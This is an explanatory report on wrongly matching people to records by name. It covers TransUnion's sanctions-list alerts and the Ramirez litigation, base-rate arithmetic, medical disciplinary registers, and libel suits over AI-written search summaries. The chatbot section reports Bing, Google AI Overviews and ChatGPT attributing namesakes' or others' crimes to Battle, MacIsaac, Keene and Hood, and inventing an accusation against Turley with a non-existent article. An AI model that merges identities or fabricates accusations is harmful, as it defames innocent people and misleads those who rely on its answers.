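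Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion in 2005 after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the jury's verdict in her favour and said TransUnion should at least have compared birth dates where it had them. The Treasury also warned the company that a product without basic checks could harm innocent people. That November TransUnion began to require an exact match on first and last name and changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match", but it kept matching by name alone until 2013.

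In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. They chose a car and agreed on terms, and the dealer ran a credit check on the couple. The salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on "a terrorist list", and refused to check further or show him the report. Ramirez's wife had to apply for credit by herself and bought the car about an hour later.

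The software had matched Ramirez to Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, who was born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, who was born in the 1960s. Ramirez was born in 1976 and had the middle initial L. The report that the dealer received included all of these details.

When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that his report contained no alert. The copy the company mailed him didn't have one either, because TransUnion removed the alerts from consumers' copies. The next day it sent a separate letter telling him that his name was a potential match to the sanctions list, but the letter didn't explain how to dispute the match. Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad and consulted a lawyer, who advised him to write to the company. TransUnion then removed the alert.

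Between January and July 2011, TransUnion sent similar letters to 8,184 other people who had asked for their credit reports. They and Ramirez made up the class in his lawsuit. The class did not include people with alerts who had never asked for a report, so its size doesn't show how many people TransUnion had flagged in total. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of the product's matches were correct.

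### Why almost every alert was false

Requiring exact names cut the product's false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. The appeals court does not define this rate, but it must be the share of innocent people whom the software flagged. If it were the share of alerts that were false, nearly all the alerts would have been correct, and TransUnion could have proved that some of them were.

Hardly anyone who applies for credit in the United States is on the sanctions list. Suppose, generously, that 10 in every million applicants are on it, and that the software catches all 10. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 people who are not on the list, so only 10 of about 5,010 alerts, or 0.2%, are correct.

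In general, let p be the share of applicants who are on the list, s the share of those people whom the software catches, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When p is very small, false alerts outnumber true ones unless f is about as small as p. Here f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alerts to be correct. Software that compares only names can hardly achieve that, because listed people have names that many others share.

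In the Florida fingerprint study, the name check flagged innocent people slightly more often than TransUnion's product did before the change. Yet about two thirds of its flags were correct, because more than one in ten applicants had a record.

| Check | People with a record or on the list | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida name check | 11.4% | 5.5% | 67% |
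| Sanctions list, similar names | 0.001% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Sanctions list, exact names | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Sanctions list, exact names and full birth date | 0.001% | 0.000025% | 98% |

The three sanctions-list rows use the assumed 10 in a million. The last also assumes that an innocent namesake has a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing a listed person's full birth date, as in the earlier formula for namesakes. In practice, checking birth dates would help less, because some entries on the list have incomplete dates. For one of Ramirez's two supposed matches, the list gave only a decade of birth, though that was enough to rule him out.

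Even without careless matching, a fairly accurate check will produce mostly false accusations if it is run on everybody and the offence is rare enough. A bureau with 200 million files that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would wrongly flag a million people. A model that searched for misconduct by every person mentioned to it would have a similar problem, although less severe for common offences than for terrorism.

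### Why most of the class could not sue

A jury awarded each class member about $7,337, or $60 million in all. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million by cutting the punitive damages, but held that all 8,185 people had a right to sue. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered concrete harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

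The dispute was over standing, the rule that a person must have suffered a real injury to bring a case in federal court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress cannot create such an injury simply by passing a law. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the harm must have a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation. According to *Grokking the Supreme Court’s TransUnion Decision*, an analysis on Eric Goldman's blog, the majority found that people whose alerts had gone to lenders had an injury like that of someone defamed, because another person had received the false claim.

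TransUnion had not sent a lender any report on the other 6,332 people during the seven months that the case covered. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court held that a misleading alert in a company's internal files is not by itself a concrete harm. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters, because nobody else had shown that they had even opened theirs.

Murguia, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, had taken a broader view. She reasoned that credit reports exist to be passed on, and that TransUnion could send one to a lender at a moment's notice, sometimes without the person's knowledge. The letters could also frighten recipients. McKeown dissented on this point, drawing the same line the Supreme Court later did. Four justices sided with the wider class. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote that TransUnion's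 misconduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress".

The ruling did not find the unsent alerts to be accurate. It decided who could claim damages for them in a federal court.

### How people respond to a possible match

A company or a model could report a possible namesake's record with a warning that it may belong to someone else, instead of staying silent. The Ramirez case does not show that such warnings fail, because his dealer did not see the cautious wording. TransUnion had switched to "potential match" three months before he went to the dealership, but the alert on the dealer's copy stated in capitals that the "input name matches name on the OFAC database". TransUnion relied on this difference when it argued on appeal that Ramirez's experience was not typical of the class. At trial it had also blamed reports getting "garbled" in several transmissions on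 the way to the dealer, according to Vorys' *A Record FCRA Verdict Entered Against TransUnion*, which may be how the cautious wording was lost.

Read literally, the alert meant only that the customer's name matched one on the list, which was true. The salesman took it to mean that the customer was on the list, even though the birth dates in the report showed otherwise. His incentives probably contributed to the mistake, since selling a car to someone on the list could bring a large fine, while turning away an innocent customer would lose the dealer at most one sale.

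The other 1,852 class members whose reports went out would be best placed to show how lenders respond to "potential match", since most of their alerts presumably used the new wording. But the trial produced no evidence about whether lenders had refused them credit or treated them as Ramirez's dealer had treated him. The Supreme Court still let them sue, so it did not think the cautious wording made the alerts harmless.

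Ramirez received the cautious version in TransUnion's letter, and he cancelled his holiday. A car dealer had already turned him away, so we can't attribute the cancellation to the letter alone. The letter also explained that financial institutions must verify whether a customer with a matching name is really the person on the list, which the car salesman had refused to do.

The Florida clerks who reviewed possible matches to criminal records caught nearly all the false ones. Like the salesman, they had the identifying details in front of them, but their job was to compare those details. TransUnion could have compared them itself, and then the salesman would have had no alert to misread.

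## Disciplinary records of doctors and other licensed professionals

When a medical board suspends a doctor, it already knows which John Miller the order applies to because it issued his licence. Unlike a screening company or a credit bureau, it does not have to match the order to a person. But a hospital, pharmacy or patient may later search for the order by name and risk mistaking one person for another. That risk depends on which register they can use and what it lists besides the name.

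### What exists and who may see it

The National Practitioner Data Bank, the broadest American collection of disciplinary records, is closed to the public. Congress authorised it in 1986 to stop incompetent doctors from leaving their histories behind when they moved to another state, and it opened in 1990. State boards report the doctors they discipline, hospitals report restrictions of more than 30 days on what a doctor may do there, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must query the Data Bank when a practitioner applies to work there and every two years afterwards, according to *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Licensing boards may also query it, and practitioners can ask for their own records.

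Anyone can download NPDB's *Public Use Data File*, which contains selected variables from the reports. It is useless for looking up a doctor because, as HRSA's *National Practitioner Data Bank 2006 Annual Report* explains, it leaves out information that identifies individual practitioners. (HRSA is the federal agency that runs the Data Bank.)

State medical boards, by contrast, publish their orders. Entries in the North Carolina Medical Board's *Adverse Actions Report* (2026) for January and February give the practitioner's full name, licence number and town, the date of the action and the reason for it. The boards also pool their data through their national federation, the FSMB. Its database covers every doctor with an active US licence and includes disciplinary actions since the early 1960s, according to FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*.

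The inspector general of the federal health department publishes a list of people and companies barred from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes for reasons such as fraud or patient abuse. The public register for stockbrokers is BrokerCheck, a free website run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. It gives each broker a number that stays the same when the broker changes firms or moves to another state. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council keeps one public register of doctors for the whole country and gives each doctor a seven-digit reference number.

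| Register | Open to the public | Includes people with clean records | Best way to tell namesakes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Practitioner Data Bank | No | No | Social security number, or several other details together |
| State medical board websites | Yes | Yes | State licence number |
| Federal exclusion list | Yes | No | Social security number, which the user must supply |
| BrokerCheck | Yes | Yes | National broker number |
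| General Medical Council register | Yes | Yes | National reference number |

A name search is more likely to mislead when the register leaves out people with clean records. A search of the exclusion list for John Miller finds only John Millers whom the government has excluded, and a user who finds just one may assume he is the right one. Criminal court files have the same gap, since they contain no entry for a John Miller who has never been charged. A medical board's licence search returns every John Miller the board has licensed, so the user can at least see that there are two.

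### How the Data Bank matches a report to a doctor

Besides the practitioner's name, the Data Bank's report form has fields for other names used, sex, birth date, address, professional schools, licences, social security number and National Provider Identifier, a number that American health care providers use for billing. The required fields vary with the type of report. The system rejects any report with a required field left blank, and Data Bank guidance makes the board or hospital responsible for finding the missing information.

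A hospital that queries the Data Bank supplies similar details. It can enter up to 60 active or inactive licence numbers for one practitioner, and the Data Bank also asks for the professional school and year of graduation. The Data Bank releases a report only if the details in the query match those in the report. Its *Query Processing* warns that a hospital may miss a report about the right doctor if it enters these details wrongly.

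GAO's *National Practitioner Data Bank Continues to Experience Problems* (1993) gives the fullest account of what happens when details are missing or disagree. If the report and the query both had a social security number, the data bank's software could easily tell whether they concerned the same person. If either lacked one, the software compared other details, such as licence numbers and graduation dates, and needed at least two to agree. When only one agreed, it set the case aside for someone to research by hand, which usually added 7 to 10 days.

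This happened often because only 31% of reports and 46% of queries included a social security number. In its first 16 months the Data Bank set aside 6,895 cases, over 90% of which would have gone through automatically if both the report and the query had included the number. At first the staff could not resolve these cases because the system gave them no access to the files they needed. Answers to about 6,500 queries, which GAO describes as concerning practitioners with reports on file, were up to 16 months late. Refusing to guess protected doctors from being linked to their namesakes' records, but it also kept many true records from the hospitals that had asked for them.

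By 2000 the software still needed a certain amount of identical information before it accepted a match, and staff still compared the doubtful ones.

### Notice and disputes

The Data Bank notifies a practitioner whenever it processes a report about him, so if a board has reported the wrong John Miller, he should find out. The board must then void the report and file a new one that names the right man, and the Data Bank tells everyone who received the false report in the past three years to destroy their copies. The doctor can't correct a birth date or any other identifier himself, because the Data Bank accepts changes only from whoever filed the report.

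If the board won't act, he can mark the report as disputed. The Data Bank tells everyone who received the report in the past three years, and all future recipients, that it is disputed, but doesn't review it at this stage. Before he can request a review, he must spend 60 days trying to settle the matter with the board, unless it refuses in writing sooner, according to NPDB's *Dispute Process*. The federal reviewers then compare the report with the board's written record. They don't consider whether the punishment was fair, but a doctor mistaken for a namesake doesn't need them to, since the record should show that the board punished somebody else.

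These safeguards work less well against a false match. Suppose a board correctly reports the surgeon, and the Data Bank later attaches that report to a hospital's query about the paediatrician. The notice went to the surgeon years ago, so the paediatrician will learn of the mistake only if the hospital mentions it or a query about his own record returns the same report.

### What the official reviews counted

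Nobody appears to have published a false-match rate for the Data Bank. GAO's 1993 review comes closest. It found six cases in which organisations had told the Data Bank that they had received confidential information they weren't entitled to. In three of them, the contractor running the system had matched a report to the wrong practitioner.

The Data Bank had processed about 1.6 million queries by August 1992, but three errors in 1.6 million would be a very misleading rate because, like First Advantage's corrections, it covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed. GAO recommended safeguards comparable to those of the state boards' federation, which checked by hand that a report concerned the right doctor before releasing it. The health department replied that its controls were sufficient. It promised to improve how it handled mail but did not address the matching errors.

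GAO's later review found far more errors, though of a different kind. Of 252 state licensing reports filed in September 1999, 11% were inaccurate or misleading about how severely or how often a board had disciplined someone. About a third of 79 reports of hospital restrictions had coding errors. GAO tested accuracy by checking whether a report's codes matched its written description. A report against the wrong John Miller could have passed this test, because its codes could still match its description.

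HRSA's 2006 figures on disputes do not isolate mistaken identity either. At the end of that year, 3.6% of licensing reports, 13.5% of reports of hospital restrictions and 3.2% of malpractice reports were in dispute. The government had resolved 1,785 requests for a formal review since the Data Bank opened, and 148 of these led to the removal of a report. HRSA does not break the 148 down by reason. The number of reports about the wrong person could also be higher than 148, because a board that admits such a mistake can void its report without a review.

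Corrections can also fail. One state reported that it had revoked a practitioner's licence for not completing required training, but the practitioner proved the state wrong. The state told the Data Bank about the mistake in February 2000. When GAO queried the Data Bank that July, it received both the original report and the correction, the only records on file about that practitioner.

Even so, false matches are probably a small share of the reports that hospitals receive, because true ones are common. About 14% of queries in 2006 found at least one report. If the Data Bank wrongly attached a report to one in every thousand practitioners who had none, about 0.6% of positive answers would be false, according to the formula used for the sanctions list. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only a guess. The same formula gave a false share of over 99% for TransUnion's terrorist alerts.

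Missing reports may be a bigger problem. By the end of 2006, 48.9% of the hospitals registered with the Data Bank had never reported a restriction on anyone. The health department's inspector general concluded in 1999 that hospitals would report more if they faced penalties for failing to. Users should not rely on the Data Bank alone to verify someone's credentials, according to its guidebook, which a federal court quoted in *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025).

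### Registers that leave the last step to the user

An employer that hires someone on the federal exclusion list may have to pay a penalty, so it has the same reason as Ramirez's car dealer to turn away anyone whose name matches. But according to the HHS inspector general's *LEIE Quick Tips & Instructions*, a matching first and last name is "not sufficient", and users must always finish by checking a Social Security number.

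To check a match, the employer opens the entry on the website and types in the applicant's number. The site reports whether it belongs to the excluded person, without revealing anyone's number. Privacy law keeps the numbers out of the downloadable version of the list, so people who use that version have to check matches on the website.

Employers usually have an applicant's social security number, but the mother does not have her paediatrician's, and a model answering her question would not either. Some entries lack a social security number or a birth date, and for those the inspector general's office tells users to ask whether the office has any other information about the person.

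Schools face a similar task when hiring teachers. American states share the names of teachers they have disciplined through a clearinghouse that NASDTEC, an association of state teacher-licensing officials, runs for them. A name search returns possible matches, and the searcher has to work out whether one of them is the applicant. The Data Bank does that comparison before it releases a report, but ProviderTrust's *How To Understand Your NPDB Continuous Query Consolidated Report*, a vendor's help page, still tells recipients to confirm that the report is about the right person.

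### Andre Celestin and Brian Yu

In February 2015 Dr. Andre Celestin had to close his office in West Palm Beach, Florida, temporarily because he shared his name with a dead New York surgeon convicted of Medicare fraud. WUSF's *Mix-up Brings Strife for Doctor Whose Name Matches Fraudster* (2015) reports that some pharmacies stopped filling his prescriptions and that his patients heard his licence was suspended, although it was clear and active. Becker's Hospital Review's *Florida physician forced to close doors over mistaken identity* adds that some patients went without their medication.

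CVS, one of the pharmacy chains, blamed an outside claims processor that had apparently confused the two names. Almost any detail besides the name would have distinguished the men, who had practised in different states and one of whom was dead. Celestin's licence record was correct throughout, so a pharmacist who looked it up could have seen that he was allowed to practise.

The official record itself was wrong in the case of Dr. Brian Yu. He worked in Texas but still had a licence in Illinois, where an infectious disease doctor had the same name. Illinois terminated the Texas doctor's licence and sent him to collections because the other doctor's cheque had bounced. CBS News' *Doctor's Medical License Terminated* reports that he spent weeks trying to sort this out before the state apologised.

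A patient who saw the word "terminated" might well have assumed misconduct rather than an unpaid fee. Checking Yu's identity would not have helped a model avoid the mistake, because the termination was in his own file. A licence number prevents confusion only if the people who update the register use it, and in this case they seem to have used the name instead.

### Why licensing records are easier than court records

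Except in cases like Yu's, a model is much more likely to match a disciplinary order to the right person than to do so with a criminal conviction. One reason is that the United States has only about a million doctors, so fewer candidates share the same name.

The board's order also comes with a licence number unique to that doctor within the state, whereas a court file may lack even a birth date. A model that reads the board's website gets the link between order and doctor directly from the board rather than through a background check company.

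The mother probably doesn't know her paediatrician's licence number, but she knows where he works and that he treats children. That may be enough for her, or a model helping her, to pick him out from the John Millers in the state's licence search. His entry gives the number, so she can look for orders against it and ignore those against other John Millers.

### Several licences, changed names and old copies

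A doctor who has worked in several states may have a different licence number in each, so another state may have disciplined the paediatrician even if his own state's page is clean. State boards also act on each other's decisions. In GAO's 1999 sample, 26 licensing reports followed an action by another state, and more than half of them didn't explain which state had acted first or why, so a reader could easily mistake one offence for two.

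Doctors in different states may also have the same number, so it is only useful together with the state. LexisNexis' *Health Care Provider Sanctions Search Form* has separate boxes for the number and the state. BrokerCheck and the General Medical Council avoid the problem by using one nationwide number for each person.

Name changes cause missed matches here too. The exclusion list gives only the name the inspector general knew when excluding the person, so users have to search for every former name, and for a Jane Smith-Jones they also have to search for Jane Smith and Jane Jones. The extra searches find more of the right people, but they also bring up other excluded people with those names.

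Copies of a register go out of date. EZIZ's *List of Physicians Disciplined by the CA Medical Board* (2021), on a website for California's vaccination programmes, has 92 pages of names and licence numbers. It dates from March 2021, so it can't include any later order, and it doesn't show what a doctor did or when. The exclusion list changes every month as the inspector general adds some people and reinstates others, so a commercial site that misses an update may still list a nurse who is allowed to work again. A model searching the web could easily find such a copy before the original. If the copy gives a licence number, the model can use it to look up the current entry on the board's own site.

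## Chatbots and search summaries that accused the wrong person

People often type a name into a search engine without adding any other detail. An ordinary results page lists links about several people with that name, and the user has to tell them apart. Microsoft and Google now put an AI-written summary above the links, and it usually describes one person. Three people have sued, alleging that such a summary attributed someone else's crimes to them. Two of them had a name similar to the offender's, and the third had a different name but was part of the same story.

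### Jeffery Battle

Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran, runs a business as "the Aerospace Professor" and teaches part-time at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. In May 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he found that Microsoft's Bing search engine was describing him as a convicted terrorist. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) quotes the text from Battle's legal complaint. A search for "Jeffery Battle" returned a short biography that correctly listed his company, military service, teaching and degrees. It continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", and gave the crimes as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, with two more years for refusing to testify before a grand jury.

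The prison sentence was that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who belonged to a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*. Bing's biography linked to his Wikipedia page. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows libel cases about AI, found nothing in common between the two men except similar names. He also knew of no other website that connected them, according to a post quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, so Bing probably made the connection itself instead of copying someone else's mistake.

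The screening company First Advantage at least required a second detail to match besides the name. Bing seems to have had no second match, and even the names were only similar.

Battle says he reported the error to Microsoft repeatedly and got a case number. According to his complaint, the false results disappeared from Bing at times but came back at other web addresses or alongside his book. Similarly, First Advantage corrected its error once, then reported Ricky Williams's record as Richard's again.

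On 7 July 2023 Battle sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland for $25 million plus punitive damages, representing himself. He alleged that he had stopped marketing his book and his business, that he risked being detained by mistake and that his family needed to move for their safety. He also wanted Microsoft to keep the false information out of Bing permanently.

On 23 October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland put Battle's lawsuit on hold and sent the dispute to arbitration, without considering whether the biography was libellous. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and the terms of use required account holders to take disputes about Microsoft's services, including Bing, to a private arbitrator. According to Microsoft, he accepted the latest version of those terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he had sued, by clicking a button labelled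 "Next". The court held in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024) that the agreement covered his claims. No result of the arbitration appears to be public.

### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who has won a Juno, Canada's main music award. The Sipekne'katik First Nation had booked him for a concert on 19 December 2025. Shortly beforehand, it cancelled the concert and confronted him with an AI Overview, the summary Google often puts at the top of its search results.

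MacIsaac told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that the Overview falsely listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor. It also listed him as being on the national sex offender registry. He later learned that the material came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation* that the other man is from Newfoundland.

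Only the surname seems to have matched. Even RealPage, the tenant-screening company, allegedly looked for an approximate match on the first name and birth date as well. The two men come from the same part of the country, which may have made the match look stronger than it was. Surnames cluster by region, so a shared region adds little evidence once the surname matches.

Newspapers made this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. Browning describes an Arkansas newspaper that reported the indictment of a lawyer called Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a photograph of another Arkansas lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh, who sued and won.

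Godin writes that the false claim appeared in MacIsaac's biography when someone googled his name. The concert's organisers apparently saw a biography of the right musician with another man's convictions in it, and the correct details would have made the false ones easier to believe. If the Overview had described only the man from Newfoundland, the organisers might have noticed that he was not a fiddler.

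Like the car dealer in Sergio Ramirez's case, the First Nation acted on the match and had little to lose by turning an innocent person away. But it told MacIsaac why, so he could answer the accusation, and it later apologised publicly. Google also apologised, according to MacIsaac. In Townsend's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him* (2026), he worries that he could have been at a border and ended up in jail.

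In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice of discontinuance ended the case on 29 July. A discontinuance is not a ruling, so it doesn't show whether his claim would have succeeded.

### James Keene

In 1997, James "Jimmy" Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison and help gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court convicted Hall, and Keene had his own conviction expunged. Apple TV adapted his memoir about this into the series *Black Bird*.

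Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews made at least four false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Volokh's post *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (Reason, 2026) quotes the court's account of them.

| Search | What the Overview allegedly stated about Keene |
|---|---|
| Jimmy Keene net worth | He was serving life without parole for multiple convictions |
| Jimmy Keene net worth | He was serving life without parole for murdering three women |
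| Jimmy Keene net worth | He had a conviction for drug trafficking |
| Is Jimmy Keene still alive | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |

The life sentence presumably came from Hall's part of the story. Each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page, but Keene says the page did not contain the false statements. He also says relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two Overviews. He complained to Google on 27 May and 31 May, and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error.

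Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Overviews are only starting points for research because they carry a warning that they may include mistakes, and that users could easily check them against the linked article. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene's suit proceed over all the statements except the one about drug trafficking.

Durkin left the warning for later, because Keene's lawyer had run test searches in which no warning appeared. He was more decisive about the link, reasoning that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants a fact and has no particular reason to doubt the answer and open the source. A citation makes the Overview look like a summary of facts in the source. He distinguished the case from *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT had given a journalist repeated signs that its output might be wrong. At this stage a judge has to assume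 that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish what Google displayed.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he accuses Google of continuing to publish false statements. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in Butner, almost a year after his last complaint. Others allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Another allegedly attributed his ten-year sentence to a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge.

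If Keene is right, these later statements exaggerate his own criminal record, unlike the life sentence, which came from Hall's. In the New Jersey study of background checks, companies also identified some people correctly but misreported their cases.

Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint but "$250.000.000", apparently $250 million, elsewhere in it, and does not explain the difference. Google had not answered the complaint by mid-October, and no court has decided whether Keene's allegations are true.

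### Brian Hood

ChatGPT made a similar mistake about Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Years earlier he had alerted the authorities and journalists to bribery of foreign officials by agents of Securency, a banknote printing business then owned by Australia's central bank. In early 2023 he found that ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had been involved in bribing officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and had gone to prison for it.

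In March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a concerns notice, the formal first step towards a defamation suit in Australia. He decided not to sue. Browning reports that a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as a whistleblower, and that Hood thought his media campaign had drawn attention to the problem. A lawsuit would also have been expensive, and he would have had to show how many people had seen the false answer.

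Hood and Keene became known for helping to expose somebody else's crime, so most articles that mention them also discuss that crime. Witnesses, victims, lawyers and investigators are in the same position. Unlike the paediatrician, they can be at risk of being wrongly accused even if nobody shares their name.

### Which errors an identity check would stop

Browning classifies chatbot libel by how the false statement arises. He calls Battle's case "libel by juxtaposition", because Bing combined true facts about two people. He counts Hood's as "libel by hallucination", the category for output that is untrue. But the bribery in Hood's case really happened, and other people were responsible for it. ChatGPT gave Hood the wrong role in a real story, although it may have invented the prison term. This difference may not matter to a lawyer, since the statement about Hood was false either way.

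The accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley is a better example of fabrication. In April 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing students. It cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist, mentioned a trip to Alaska that never took place and named a university where he had never taught. There was no guilty professor with whom ChatGPT could have confused him.

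An identity check compares details such as a middle name, home town or employer to see whether a document is about the person in question. A source check compares the answer with the document it relies on. The table shows which check would probably have caught each error, assuming the accounts of Battle, MacIsaac and Keene are correct.

| Person | Error | Identity check | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|
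| Jeffery Battle | Merged two people | Yes | No |
| Ashley MacIsaac | Merged two people | Yes | No |
| James Keene, life sentence | Gave him another person's role | No | Yes |
| James Keene, gun dealing | Exaggerated his own record | No | Yes, if the source was accurate |
| Brian Hood | Gave him another person's role | No | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley | Fabricated the accusation | Only by luck | Yes |

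A source check and an identity check can't replace each other. The Wikipedia page on Jeffrey Leon Battle would have supported Bing's sentence about prison, so a source check would have passed it. The page Google cited about Keene may well have concerned the right man, in which case an identity check would have passed that claim. Turley is marked "only by luck" because ChatGPT happened to name a university that didn't match his career, when it could just as easily have named the right one.

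The two mergers needed different identity checks. Someone who typed "Jeffery Battle" might have meant either man, especially as people often misspell names, so Bing could have asked which one or described them separately. The First Nation was looking for Ashley MacIsaac the musician, so Google needed to check whether the articles about the convictions were about him. Asking which person the First Nation meant would not have helped. Comparing first names would probably have been enough or, failing that, home provinces or professions.

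None of these cases is a simple one in which the whole answer describes a different person with the same name. The closest case involving a search summary may be a German one about businesses. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* describes how an AI Overview confused two publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Pharmacies made the same kind of mistake when they confused Dr. Andre Celestin with a dead surgeon, but that error apparently came from a claims processor, not a chatbot.

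To prevent all of these accusations, models would have had to stay silent about people's crimes even when nobody asked about them. Two of the accusations followed questions about misconduct: a fellow law professor was researching sexual harassment cases when ChatGPT accused Turley, and the searches about the German publishers included the word "scam". In the other cases, nobody is known to have asked about wrongdoing. People searched for Battle's name, for Keene's net worth and for whether Keene was alive, and the First Nation apparently searched for a musician it had booked. A model that refused to answer questions like "Has Dr. John Miller been disciplined?" could still have produced the accusations against Battle, Keene and MacIsaac. Leaving crimes out of general biographies would have prevented those, but it would work badly for Keene and Hood, whose own accomplishments make little sense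 without the crimes they helped to expose.

### Why the incidents give no error rate

In posts collected in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh counts at least nine libel suits over AI output in US courts. That count doesn't measure how often AI models accuse the wrong person. It leaves out MacIsaac, who sued in Canada, and Hood, who didn't sue, and it includes several suits that don't involve namesakes.

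The number of false accusations could be much larger than the number of lawsuits. Suppose, for illustration, that people search for somebody by name 10 million times a day. If one summary in a million contained a false accusation, there would be about 3,650 a year. If one in 100 million did, there would be about 37. Either rate could have led to the nine lawsuits.

First Advantage's count of corrections was also incomplete, but the company knew how many reports it had produced. For search summaries, the number of searches is unknown too, at least outside the companies that run them. It is also unclear what to count. Keene alleges that the same search produced three different statements at different times, one of which is no longer part of his case. That could count as one error about one person, as two or three false summaries, or as more if every viewing counts.

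The people in these cases were also unusually likely to discover the mistake. Battle was promoting a book, Keene was the subject of a television series, and MacIsaac's client told him why it had cancelled. A landlord who reads a false summary and chooses another tenant may never mention it. The rejected applicant could later search for his own name and get a correct summary.

For the same reason, these cases don't show that mergers are about as common as mistakes about someone's role. More is written about well-known people, which gives a model more material to recognise them by, but also more stories in which to confuse them with somebody else. The paediatrician may have only a page on his clinic's website. If most of what a model finds under his name is about the suspended surgeon, his risk of a false match could be higher than MacIsaac's, and he would be less likely to hear about it.

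To estimate how often models accuse the wrong person, researchers would have to choose the people before knowing whether a model had accused them of anything. They would then have to ask the same questions about each person several times and compare the answers with records they had independently matched to that person, as the Florida researchers did with fingerprints.

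## Legal liability for accusing the wrong namesake

Battle, MacIsaac and Keene all sued over AI-written summaries, but no court has yet decided whether any of those summaries was libellous. English judges held more than a century ago that a newspaper's innocent mistake about who is meant can still be libel, though later law softened that rule. Judges in the United States and Germany are now working out how much a developer's innocence should count when a machine makes the mistake.

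### Artemus Jones and Harold Newstead

The Sunday Chronicle, an English newspaper, once printed a sketch of a motor show at the French seaside. Its correspondent claimed to have seen Artemus Jones there "with a woman not his wife", according to the case summary *E Hulton and Co v Jones*. He had invented the name and made Jones a churchwarden in Peckham, a part of London, according to Casebriefs' *E. Hulton & Co. v. Jones*. But there was a real Thomas Artemus Jones, a barrister from North Wales who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham. He sued, and people who knew him testified that they had thought the article was about him. The jury awarded him £1,750.

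The newspaper appealed and lost. In the House of Lords' decision, *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909), Lord Loreburn held that a publisher can't escape liability by proving that it never meant to defame the plaintiff. Libel depends on whom reasonable readers who know the circumstances would take the words to mean. The newspaper would have won if such readers would have recognised the name as a stock comic character's. Loreburn thought the damages heavy but left them alone, partly because the jury could have found the paper reckless, given that the real Jones had written for it under his own name.

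The newspaper lost the case even though it had called its Artemus Jones a churchwarden and the man who sued was not one. This may be because the name is so rare that readers who knew one Artemus Jones had little reason to expect another.

The Daily Express accurately reported that Harold Newstead, a "30-year-old Camberwell man", had gone to prison for bigamy. He was a barman, but another Harold Newstead, also about 30, helped in his father's hairdressing business in the same part of London. The hairdresser's son sued. The newspaper argued that its report was true of the man it meant. In November 1939 the Court of Appeal rejected that defence because a statement that is true of one man can still defame another.

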